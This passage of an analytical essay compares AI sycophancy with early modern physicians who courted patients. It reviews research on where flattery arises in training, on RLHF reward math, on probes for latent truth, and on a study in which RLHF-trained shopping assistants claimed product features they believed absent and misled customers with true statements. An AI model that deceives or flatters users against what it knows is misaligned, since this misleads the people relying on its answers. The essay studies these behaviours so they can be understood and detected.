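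The patients knew a fair amount about medicine by the standards of the time. Shapin (2003), in *Trusting George Cheyne*, describes a medical vocabulary that physicians and laypeople shared in early modern England. Laypeople knew what it meant to have a bilious disposition and why a physician might bleed them around the equinox, and they could dispute his advice in the same terms. Cheyne, a fashionable physician, opened a book on health with the common saying that every man past forty is either a fool or a physician. But knowing the vocabulary, and even understanding why a physician recommended bleeding, did not help patients discover that the theory behind the treatment was wrong and that they didn't need it.

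Jewson wrote in very abstract terms and cited no original documents. In *The Metastatic Theory of Pathogenesis*, Nicolson (1988) used the writings of practising physicians to check whether patients had as much power as Jewson claimed. He relied mainly on John Symcotts, a provincial physician in seventeenth-century Bedford; Giovanni Morgagni, a celebrated professor at Padua; and Gerard van Swieten, who wrote a long commentary on Herman Boerhaave's teachings.

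All three had trouble with their patients. One of Morgagni's patients had heard that heifer's urine cured swelling like his and wanted to try it. The conditions weren't what Morgagni's authorities recommended, but he gave in, insisting only that the man drink no more than seven ounces on the first day and add two ounces each day. Van Swieten's syphilis patients refused to believe they were cured unless mercury had made them salivate, because people commonly believed that the saliva carried the disease out of the body. Symcotts wrote long letters justifying his treatments to a patient who read medical books, consulted his rivals and dosed himself.

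Nicolson concluded that Jewson was right about the patients' power but had described only half of the physicians' response. Physicians attracted customers with pleasing explanations, but they also frightened them, using "sticks as well as carrots". Nicolson examines one such threat, the *metastatic theory*, which held that illness came from harmful matter that the body tried to expel, for example through a running sore. If someone healed the sore too early, the matter could move to the brain or another vital organ and kill the patient. Only a physician, who claimed to understand the inside of the body, could say when it was safe to treat the outside.

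The theory gave a physician an argument against each of his competitors. Symcotts used it to warn patients off a popular medical book, an itinerant practitioner, and surgeons who worked without a physician. He told one patient about Sir Thomas Nevil, who had a surgeon heal a running sore on his leg in the autumn, fell ill around Christmas, and died. Symcotts thought only reopening the sore could have cured him.

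Scabies is the most revealing case because barber-surgeons and ordinary people could already treat it effectively with sulphur. Morgagni accepted that sulphur healed the skin and knew that mites often accompanied the disease, but he argued that drying up the sores could drive harmful matter inwards. He recommended internal treatment under a physician, which took months and earned more fees. Patients could see that their skin had healed, so the dispute shifted to whether sulphur caused hidden harm inside the body.

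This was approval-seeking as defined here, because it kept customers whether or not it was true, though nobody would call it flattery. A chatbot might do the same by exaggerating the danger of consulting anyone else, and a sycophancy test that measures only agreement would miss it.

Nicolson's evidence that patients had power is stronger than his evidence that this power influenced theory. The letters and case histories show patients arguing, refusing and going elsewhere, but they can't show that physicians held the metastatic theory because it was useful to them. The theory goes back to the Hippocratic writings and was reasonable enough given what people then believed about the body. Nicolson's best argument is that physicians came to use the theory differently. Medieval writers invoked it mainly to recommend a moderate diet, and he found few earlier physicians who used it against rivals.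 In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when competition had grown, this was common. He admits that further research might turn up earlier examples.

Medical education didn't protect students from these pressures. Morgagni taught at one of Europe's major medical schools, where he was a leading teacher. He dissected in public before his students and gave them a stock of cases in which patients died after ignoring physicians or trusting inferior ones. He was qualified to judge the students by the standards of the day, but he had to win and keep patients, as they would. Dissection didn't settle the question either. When Morgagni opened a body and found fluid in the chest, he took it for the matter that somebody had driven in from the skin.

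### How the hospital changed the judge

According to Jewson, the arrangement ended when medicine moved from the patient's home to the hospital, first in France after the Revolution and then elsewhere in Europe. *The reappearance of the sick man* (Gillam, 2016) describes how hospitals treated people of all classes without charge, which led doctors to look to their professional peers for recognition and income. Doctors relied on physical examination, autopsy and statistics, and wrote about disease in technical language that patients couldn't follow. Patients in hospital also had much less power to object than rich patients at home.

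The metastatic theory soon fell out of use. Surgeons began to close leg ulcers as quickly as they could, and the physiologist Claude Bernard called the discovery of the scabies mite a triumph of experimental medicine. Nicolson adds that doctors had by then organised as a profession and gained a legal monopoly, so their authority depended less on winning over each patient.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change of judge, because better instruments and new discoveries arrived in the same decades. A false theory can lose ground simply because someone finds the mite. Gillam also repeats the objection that hospital doctors may have depended just as much on their reputation among the wealthy.

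*Nicholas Jewson and the disappearance of the sick man from medical cosmology* (Nicolson, 2009) reports that later research has on the whole supported Jewson. Historians have found some eighteenth-century physicians who examined patients' bodies, a practice Jewson had thought absent from bedside medicine. But these exceptions tended to occur where patients had less authority or where physicians were less attached to the theory of humours, as his explanation would predict. This correlation across places and periods is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that who judges doctors can affect what the medical profession as a whole believes.

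Modern doctors are a poor match for a model trained on lay ratings, because they spent years under other doctors before patients judged them. Eighteenth-century physicians are a closer match. Together they built an elaborate body of theory around what patients would pay for, which was worse than telling individual patients what they wanted to hear.

### What a model learns before anyone rates it

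Neither experts nor laypeople judge a model during pretraining, since its score depends only on how well it predicts text. It can still learn to agree with people, because a stated opinion helps predict the text that follows it. For example, a forum post might begin, "Antibiotics have always cured my colds. Would they help again?" The replies will often come from people who think the same, so a model that predicts agreement will predict well.

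Perez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, reported early evidence that this happens. They gave models questions in which a user first described his own views, and found that the models tended to choose the answer he would favour, even before any RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an attempt to repeat the result on OpenAI's pretrained models failed. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's models without RLHF had already learned from sample conversations with a polite assistant.

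Developers of some open models now publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at successive points in training, so researchers can see when a behavior appears. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on every major checkpoint of three such models. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised training, before any preference training. Zehr concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

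This is a serious objection to any account that blames raters alone, but it doesn't rule out their influence. Supervised training comes between pretraining and preference training, and its examples come from people or existing models. If those examples were written to please, or if developers kept only the ones raters had liked, lay approval could have shaped the models at that stage. Three open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones, whose developers don't publish their checkpoints.

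Other work suggests that at least one habit begins earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages of models, cites other researchers' finding that a suggested answer in the question began to sway the open model OLMo-2 within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. (A token is a word or part of a word, and pretraining usually runs to trillions of them.) In a further study, researchers traced internal patterns associated with sycophancy through the pretraining of two other models and found that patterns from early in training could still steer the models after post-training.

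Deferring to a suggestion can be reasonable. Most people who mention an answer in passing are right, so a model that gave their opinion no weight would predict text badly. The doctor's behavior with his patient was different because he knew the right answer and gave it up. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* distinguishes these two habits. Across 13 checkpoints from five lineages, every pretrained model deferred to a claim in the question. Abandoning a correct answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained one.

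The same study suggests why earlier results conflicted. Researchers often count how many answers change when the user states an opinion, but this count depends on both how firmly the model held its answer and how far the opinion moved it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2, and the user's contrary opinion cuts those odds to a third. The chance falls to 33%, and the model switches. A model that starts at 90% drops to 75% after the same cut and keeps its answer. By a simple count, only the first model is sycophantic, although the opinion moved both equally. Post-training changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than it changes how far a claim moves them, so comparing counts from before and after post-training can easily mislead.

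### What ratings add

Even if some flattery comes from pretraining, ratings may increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which sycophancy rises, namely that sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model would give before RLHF. Suppose the chatbot, asked about the patient's cold 100 times, endorses the antibiotic 30 times. If 12 of the 20 highest-scoring answers endorse it, they make up 60% of the top group against 30% overall, and training towards the top group will produce more of them, whereas if only four of the 20 do (20%), training will produce fewer. If the model never endorsed the antibiotic before RLHF, there would be no such answers for the ratings to amplify.

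The condition helps reconcile Zehr's results with the common observation that sycophancy grows during preference training. A habit can begin in pretraining and become stronger later. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, a large Anthropic model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users thought of a piece of work and to change its answers to suit their beliefs, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Training on human preferences therefore seems to strengthen some kinds of sycophancy without being the source of all of them.

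Raters differ in what they can check. A crowd-worker comparing two replies about antibiotics for a cold may know no more than the patient, but unlike a user rating a reply to her own question, he isn't sick and has no belief of his own at stake. A physician hired to rate the same replies would spot the error. She might be a better judge than the patient's own doctor, because she has no patients waiting and doesn't have to worry about their reviews. If developers used only raters like her, comparing chatbots with doctors who court patients could overstate the risk.

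A developer can also have another model mark answers against written rules. The rules might require an answer to correct false medical beliefs, and patients' ratings can't override that requirement. But this works only if the marking model recognises the false belief and hasn't learned to favour agreeable answers in its own training. Morgagni's students depended on their teacher's judgment in a similar way.

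For reasoning tasks, developers now rely heavily on verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly with automatic checks of mathematics and programming answers. For general conversation, it still used reward models built on preferences. Automatic checks can also be unreliable, since a program may pass a weak unit test without working properly.

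Outsiders can't calculate how much of a commercial model's training comes from each kind of judge. OpenAI, for instance, has named the signals it combines but not their weights. Figures for computing power wouldn't settle the question either, because a company could devote most of its reinforcement learning to mathematics and the model might still learn how to answer a worried patient from a comparatively small number of ratings.

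### Gradient descent and lay approval are different claims

Gradient descent works the same way whether the score comes from an answer key, a physician or a thumbs-up button. Its use means that the score matters, but is no reason to think that models must be worse flatterers than doctors, as people sometimes argue, or that the analogy understates or overstates the risk. How strongly a score shapes a model compared with a doctor is a separate question.

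If developers trained a model on lay approval, comparing it to a modern doctor understates the risk, because qualified judges taught the doctor which answers were right before patients could reward him for wrong ones. This difference may be modest if Freidson was right that training has only a weak influence on later practice, and it largely disappears if the comparison is with an eighteenth-century physician.

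The analogy with experts who court lay approval overstates the risk in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks supply much of the training. A model trained to solve equations against an answer key has been held to a stricter standard than most human experts ever are. The same reasoning doesn't apply to medical conversation, where the model may have learned its manner from people who couldn't check what it told them.

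Pretraining complicates the comparison because it has no close human counterpart. Medical students also grow up among people who agree with one another, but examiners mark them down for repeating popular errors about antibiotics, whereas a model in pretraining scores better for predicting those errors wherever they appear in its text. Even if a developer used no lay raters, post-training would still start with a model inclined to defer to what users say. Anyone who assumes that only lay judges can make a model flatter people will underestimate this risk.

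## Second check: whether approval changes beliefs or only statements

The doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for a cold knew it wouldn't help. If a colleague had asked him about the case over lunch, he would probably have admitted that the patient had a virus and that he had wanted her to leave happy. A doctor who had convinced himself the antibiotic would help would have given his colleague the same answer he gave the patient.

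Both doctors harm the patient equally, but the first doctor's error is easier to discover. Someone who asks him the right question in the right setting can get the truth out of him. Questioning the second doctor doesn't help, because he has no better answer to give. His colleagues can find the error only by comparing his advice with other evidence.

People who think models are more dangerous flatterers than humans sometimes argue that a human flatterer keeps his knowledge and changes only what he says, whereas gradient descent reshapes a model's whole cognition. Evidence can test both claims. For a model, "belief" here means information that shapes its answers across many tasks and phrasings, whether or not the model has anything like a conviction.

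### How people come to believe what they tell others

In 1978 the psychologists Higgins and Rholes reported an effect now known as *saying is believing*. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, repeated their experiment with 65 students in Cologne. Each student read a short essay about a man called Michael, whose behaviour could seem good or bad. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) give an example of such a passage, in which Michael hardly ever changes his mind once he has decided something, which a reader could see as persistent or stubborn.

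The student then had to describe Michael in writing to another volunteer, Armin, who supposedly knew him and would try to recognise him from the description. The experimenter mentioned in passing either that Armin liked Michael or that he didn't. Students wrote kinder descriptions when they had heard that Armin liked him. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told them that Armin had recognised Michael and asked them to recall the original essay as exactly as they could.

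Two coders rated each recollection from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). All the students had read the same essay, but the average rating was +0.84 among those who had written for a friendly Armin and −0.63 among those who had written for a hostile one, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. In the original experiment, the slant was still there when participants first tried to recall the essay two weeks later. Participants who expected to write a message but never wrote it showed no slant, so merely knowing what the audience thinks does not produce the effect.

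Writing a slanted message isn't enough to change the writer's memory either. After some students had written descriptions as slanted as the others', Echterhoff and colleagues told them that Armin had failed to recognise Michael. Their recollections averaged +0.16 if they had written for a friendly Armin and 0.00 if they had written for a hostile one, which is not a reliable difference. In a second experiment, students who wrote for someone from another group also slanted their messages but not their memories. The students' trust in the audience's judgment of other people accounted for the difference in memory between those who wrote for their own group and those who wrote for another.

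Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) explain these results by the speaker's motive. People tend to adopt the listener's view when they adjust what they say in order to understand the subject or feel connected to the listener, but tend not to when they do it for some other gain, such as to win the listener's favour. Pinelli et al. (2022) found that when people described someone to several audiences, their later memories of that person shifted only towards the view of an audience that had recognised the person from the description.

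This suggests the doctor would keep his knowledge. He agreed with the patient to get through a full waiting room and avoid a bad review, and he had no reason to trust her opinion about viruses. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins also found that messages and memories matched more closely when the audience had more authority on the subject, and a patient has little authority on pharmacology.

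The patient does know how she feels, though, and a doctor who hears from dozens of patients that the antibiotic worked might gradually believe them. If he likes his patients, a wish to get along with them can also start the process. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, only participants who found their audience desirable to talk to adjusted their messages at all.

These experiments measured memory for an ambiguous description of a stranger, where neither version was wrong, so they don't show that a doctor who tells patients that antibiotics cure colds will come to believe it. There is also reason for caution about their effect sizes. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports the effect again among 70 students in China, but the audience's attitude influenced the students' memories even more strongly than it influenced the messages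 that supposedly caused the slant. Because this result is odd, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Debaters who argue a side they did not choose

Competitive debating is a better test for beliefs about facts, because organisers assign sides by lot. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2022) used this to separate the effect of arguing for a position from the effect of already holding it. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, on 19 motions.

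The debaters learned the motion and their side and had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. Just before speaking, they filled in a survey on how likely certain statements were to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, which would help one side if true. Debaters could win money, and their chances were best if they reported their real beliefs.

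Schwardmann and colleagues found that the two groups of debaters held the same beliefs before they knew their sides. After the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, each side was more inclined to believe the facts that suited it, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points between them. The gap was still 5.1 points after an hour of debate in which both sides heard the opposing arguments. In the online competitions, most of the gap remained in a survey on the second day. Debaters also grew more confident that teams on their side would win in other rooms, so their confidence did not depend on their own skill.

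The debaters seem to have believed what they told the researchers, since raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on the gap in factual beliefs. They seem to have persuaded themselves partly because they spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for how one-sided their thinking had been. Self-persuasion may have helped them, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew got higher scores.

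A gap of seven points is modest. If the two sides moved equally far, a debater who would have given a statement a 50% chance gave it about 53% or 54% if it helped his side and 46% or 47% if it hurt his side. The average effect across all the measures was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among the less experienced debaters and 4 among the more experienced, but experience did not reduce debaters' overconfidence in their own side.

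People who argue for a claim therefore come to believe it somewhat more, so the argument above is too simple in assuming that the human flatterer's knowledge stays wholly intact. But the debaters argued each side for about an hour and then moved on to another motion, while a doctor may repeat the same reassurance for thirty years. The study can't show whether the small shifts in belief would add up over that time or whether the doctor would stop persuading himself, as experienced debaters partly did.

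### What one training update changes

After an evaluator signal scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning, the training program calculates how slightly increasing each of the model's adjustable numbers (its *weights*) would change the chance of the high-scoring answers. This effect is called the weight's *gradient*. The program works backwards from the answer through the model's layers, so it can trace the effect of weights far from the output. It then changes each weight in proportion to its gradient and repeats the process with new answers.

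A made-up model with only four weights illustrates how training on approval can affect knowledge. The model calculates the chance of recommending an antibiotic for a cold by adding two signals, the user's opinion (+1, because she is in favour) and the medical evidence (−1, because it is against). Each signal is multiplied by two weights. The first sets how strongly the model registers the signal, and the second sets how much the signal counts towards the answer. At the start, the opinion contributes 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 and the evidence contributes 1 × 1 × −1 = −1. The total is −0.5, which a standard formula converts into a 38% chance of recommending the drug.

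The raters like the recommendation, so training pushes the total up. Here it changes each weight by a tenth of its gradient:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly the model registers the opinion | 0.50 | +1.0 | 0.60 |
| How much the opinion counts towards the answer | 1.00 | +0.5 | 1.05 |
| How strongly the model registers the evidence | 1.00 | −1.0 | 0.90 |
| How much the evidence counts towards the answer | 1.00 | −1.0 | 0.90 |

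The total rises to −0.18 and the chance of recommending the drug to 46%. The update also raises that chance from 27% to 31% when the user gives no opinion, because the model now gives the evidence less weight, whatever the user says. The procedure doesn't separate the weights that hold medical knowledge from those that govern tact, and all four weights changed because all four affected the score. To that extent, the claim that gradient descent reshapes the whole model is right.

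Even when training can change a weight, the lasting change may be small, because a weight with a gradient near zero hardly moves and later updates can reverse earlier ones. Suppose the developer also trains the model on exam questions with an answer key. These questions contain no user opinion, so the two opinion weights have gradients of zero and don't change. The right answer is "no", so training strengthens the two evidence weights again. A model trained on both patients' ratings and exam questions could end up knowing as much medicine as before while agreeing more readily with patients.

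### How much reinforcement learning changes a model

Researchers can compare a real model's billions of weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues did this for ten models and seven training methods in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively unchanged, although nobody had designed the methods to do so. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for reinforcement learning and finds that supervised training left only about 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

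These figures are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning rebuilds the whole model. If anything, that description fits supervised training better, and supervised training can also teach a model to please. However, "unchanged" means unchanged within some tolerance, and even 5% of a model with 8 billion weights is 400 million weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found changed weights in nearly all of the model's matrices, the tables of numbers that make it up. They then measured the *rank* of the changes. A rank-one change applies a single pattern across a whole matrix, scaled up or down from row to row, while a full-rank change combines as many independent patterns as the matrix has room for. The changes were sparse but nearly full-rank, meaning that training altered few weights but in many independent patterns.

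In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab restricted training to low-rank changes to a model's weights. In its experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well as it did without the restriction, even at rank one. A model may therefore need only a simple change to learn from the score, even when ordinary training changes the weights in a complicated way.

Another measure compares the models' behavior, using the distance between the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to possible answers. Developers who use RLHF often subtract a penalty from the reward as this distance grows, so that the model can't get a high score by producing strange text. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than supervised training that reached similar performance on the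 new task. How much the model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the starting model's.

These measurements make wholesale change unlikely, but they don't directly show whether a model still has a particular belief, such as a fact about antibiotics. In the four-weight example, setting one weight to zero would remove the influence of medical evidence while leaving 75% of the weights unchanged.

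### Two reporters with the same score

Even if a model keeps its knowledge through training, its answers may not reflect it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The system's internal predictions may include the tampering, but the people watching the screen see only a diamond.

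The owners train the system to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which they are confident of the answer themselves. Two different strategies would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage and reports that. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly but differ when the footage has misled everyone, which is when the owners most need the truth.

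More training cases of the same kind don't help, because the same people supply the answers. The three researchers considered various ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising reporters that are too complicated, and for each they could describe a situation in which it fails. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so their failure to find one does not mean that ordinary training usually produces simulators.

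With lay raters, training can be more likely to produce a chatbot that predicts what the raters believe than one that reports what it knows. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers to 1,000 medical questions and hold a false belief about 50 of them. They will approve of 950 answers from a chatbot that reports what it knows, and all 1,000 from one that predicts what they believe. Training therefore favors the predictor, whereas in the vault case it favored neither.

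The predictor is more like the doctor than like someone who has persuaded himself. It may have the right information about antibiotics and use it when the person asking seems to be a pharmacologist, because a pharmacologist will believe the right answer, just as the doctor gives a colleague the true diagnosis. But posing as an expert works only for things that some human audience already knows. If the model had worked out something that no pharmacologist believes, posing as a pharmacologist would not reveal it.

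### Belief and assertion after training

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said with what they appeared to believe, before and after RLHF. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

Their test was an online shop. A customer asked an AI assistant for a product with some feature, such as 8K resolution, and could see only the prices. The assistant had private information about the products. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest of the three on offer and varied what this information showed about the requested feature: it was present, it was absent, or there was no information. The assistant could satisfy the customer most by telling him that the cheapest product had what he wanted.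 They ran 3,600 such scenarios on small open models, before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

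The largest rise came when the model had no information, which fits the finding that human experts' conclusions shift most when the facts leave room for judgment. But there was also a rise of 56 percentage points when the model had been given the answer. By contrast, the forensic experts' scores in Murrie's study hardly shifted on the tool that scored offenders from matters of record. More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction rating.

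To find out whether the model had become confused about the truth or merely careless with it, Liang and colleagues measured its beliefs separately from its sales talk. They asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's explicit claims.

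In an invented example, a model considers five claims 90% likely and five others 10% likely. If it asserts the first five and denies the others, the correlation between its beliefs and its assertions is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts three of the unlikely claims, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. If it asserts four claims from each group, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies every likely claim and asserts every unlikely one, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, so a low index rules out indifference but not systematic lying.

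After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The trained model made far more positive claims, especially about features that its multiple-choice answers rated as unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than it had lost track of the truth. They also found that *paltering* harmed customers' choices almost twice as much as before. Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, so an assistant can only do it if it still has some true statements to select from.

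This is evidence that training changed the model's statements rather than its beliefs, but it has limits. Multiple-choice answers are also model behaviour, so training could have distorted them too. The relevant facts were also in the text the assistant had just received. A model may repeat a product listing accurately while losing facts it learned in pretraining, and a health chatbot depends on those pretrained facts. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers combine it with other signals.

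Asking a model to think before answering also doesn't reliably produce the truth. When Liang and colleagues told several larger models, including GPT-4o-mini, to reason step by step first, the models produced more empty rhetoric and more paltering (misleading people with true statements). A doctor who wants a patient's approval might do the same when asked to explain a prescription, because the explanation gives him another chance to please the patient.

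### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for the truth inside a model instead of asking the model for it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a small program used to extract particular information from these numbers. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the numbers at one layer, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. She then tests it on new statements.

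Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built such a probe. It distinguished true from false statements with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but too low for a reliable lie detector.

A better test for flattery uses a model that gives false answers on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared and to answer correctly otherwise. They used probes to look for the correct answer inside the models while "Bob" was present. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings, and probing worked best in the middle layers. Training had taught these models to give false answers without removing the correct ones.

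But training rewarded the models for giving the right answer whenever Bob was absent, so it favored retaining that answer. Training may not do this for a chatbot whose raters are always the same kind of layperson. Probes can also fail when researchers move them from planted errors to natural ones, as one probe did on the RLHF-trained models of Wen and colleagues.

A successful probe shows that the truth can be worked out from a model's internal activity, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers change the pattern the probe found and check whether the model's answers change too.

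The probe may also have found something other than truth. If every true statement in its training set is also one that most people believe, a probe for popular belief will score just as well. The reporter in the vault example has the same problem. A researcher can reduce it by including statements that most people get wrong, such as that antibiotics cure colds, but she can only include errors she knows about. A probe that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the information might be present in a form that a simple program can't read.

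Researchers can examine a model's layers in sequence to see when flattery appears as the model produces an answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared how models processed the same question with and without a user's opinion. The opinion changed which answer the models favoured mainly in the late layers, and the models' internal representations of the question also differed between the two cases. The late change is consistent with a model first arriving at one answer and then giving another, but the difference in representations suggests that the change goes deeper than the final choice of words.

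Such a study examines how the model produces a single answer, so it can't show how training changed what the model knows. A model could withhold one correct answer that it still knows and have lost many others during training. To find those losses, researchers need to compare the model with a copy from before the training in question.

Debaters' beliefs shifted a little after a short time arguing one side. The small shopping assistants, trained only on satisfaction, changed their statements a great deal but their knowledge apparently much less. On this evidence, it is wrong to contrast a human mind that stays intact with an artificial one that is remade. Such a model is like a doctor who flatters patients but knows better, so in its case this check gives no reason to think the analogy understates the risk. If training on approval did remove a model's knowledge of a subject, the analogy would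 understate the risk, because most doctors who flatter patients can still tell a colleague the truth.

### Telling the outcomes apart in a given model

A developer who wants to know which kind of model she has can ask about facts that its raters tend to get wrong, and vary who seems to be asking. The expected results for a fact that the model knew before training are:

| Test | It reports what it knows | It predicts what the evaluator believes | It has lost the belief |
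|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a false belief asks | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A pharmacologist asks | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The question concerns a fact that the pharmacologist would also get wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A task depends on the fact but does not mention it | Right | Probably right | Wrong |
| A probe compares the model with its earlier copy | Truth readable in both | Truth readable in both | Truth fainter or gone |

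The developer needs to compare the model with an earlier copy, since a model that gives a wrong answer everywhere may never have known the right one. The third test is the hardest to arrange because the developer has to know something that experts don't and that the model could have worked out. She can create such cases, for example by giving the model private records that contradict what any outside expert would assume.

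For the fourth test, she might have the model write a program that checks prescriptions for errors instead of giving an opinion, and see whether the program flags an antibiotic prescribed for a cold. A model that has only learned to agree with patients will probably write this check correctly, but one that has lost the fact that antibiotics don't treat colds will omit it or get it wrong.

If the answers are still wrong, the developer can briefly retrain the model on a few hundred honest answers about, say, nutrition and astronomy, and then ask again about antibiotics. Those examples contain no information about antibiotics, so if the right answer returns, the model must have retained it. If it doesn't return, the knowledge may be gone, or the effect of the honesty training may not have carried over to a different subject. She can then train the model on the missing facts and count how many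 examples it needs compared with a model that never had them. Much faster learning would suggest that some of the knowledge had survived.

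## Third check: how strongly approval selects

A model can know that antibiotics don't treat colds and still tell the patient that they do. How often it does this depends partly on how strongly its training favoured answers that people approve of. Models are scored far more often than doctors are reviewed, and people who consider models the more dangerous flatterers often cite this difference. But we can't tell from the number of scores whether they encourage or discourage flattery, or how strongly.

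### From scores to behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse the goal developers usually set in RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from its old ones. A larger value of the parameter β (beta) makes the penalty lighter, so training pushes harder for reward.

Suppose the chatbot gives each possible answer *y* to the patient's question with probability π₀(*y*) before training and π(*y*) afterwards, and that the answer earns a reward *r*(*y*). Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

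average of *r*(*y*) − (1/β) × average of log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where both averages run over the answers that the new model gives. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, since otherwise training could still improve the total. This is only possible if *r*(*y*) − (1/β) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*,

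where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus takes the answers the model already gave and reweights them, by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

The *reward gap* is the average reward for agreeing with a user's false belief minus the average reward for correcting it. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. Dividing the probability of agreeing by the probability of correcting then cancels *Z* and leaves

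odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap).

The difference between two reward-model scores usually predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 1 means raters would choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one about 73% of the time. If the chatbot endorsed the antibiotic 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 1 to 4, or 0.25. With β = 2, training multiplies those odds by 7.4, to 1.85, so the chatbot now agrees 65% of the time.

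| Chance of agreeing before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

A model that nearly always corrects the patient is fairly safe under weak selection for approval, but strong selection can make a habit common even if it originally appeared in only one answer in a hundred.

The result depends only on the product of β and the gap. If raters chose the agreeing answer just 55% of the time, the gap would be 0.2, and β = 20 would take the model from 20% to 93%, the same as a gap of 1 at β = 4. A faint preference among raters can therefore have as much effect as a strong one if developers let training optimize strongly enough for approval.

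The formula describes the ideal result of unlimited comparisons and training that runs until nothing more can be gained. Real reward models are trained on limited data and make errors, and the usual training methods only approximate the optimum.

### A cost for agreeing

A *truth motive* is whatever makes an expert give up approval to say what is true, such as a doctor's conscience. Suppose it adds a penalty *c*, in the same units as reward, for agreeing with a false belief. The multiplier becomes exp(β × (gap − *c*)). With a gap of 1, β = 4 and *c* = 1.5, it is exp(−2), or about 0.14, and a chatbot that started out agreeing 20% of the time ends at about 3%, instead of 93% without the penalty.

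With a smaller *c* of 0.5, the chatbot still climbs to 65%, as if the developer had halved β. With *c* = 1, it stays at 20% however strongly training selects for approval. If *c* is below the gap, it only weakens the pressure to flatter, but if *c* is above the gap, it reverses that pressure, and stronger selection makes the model correct people more often.

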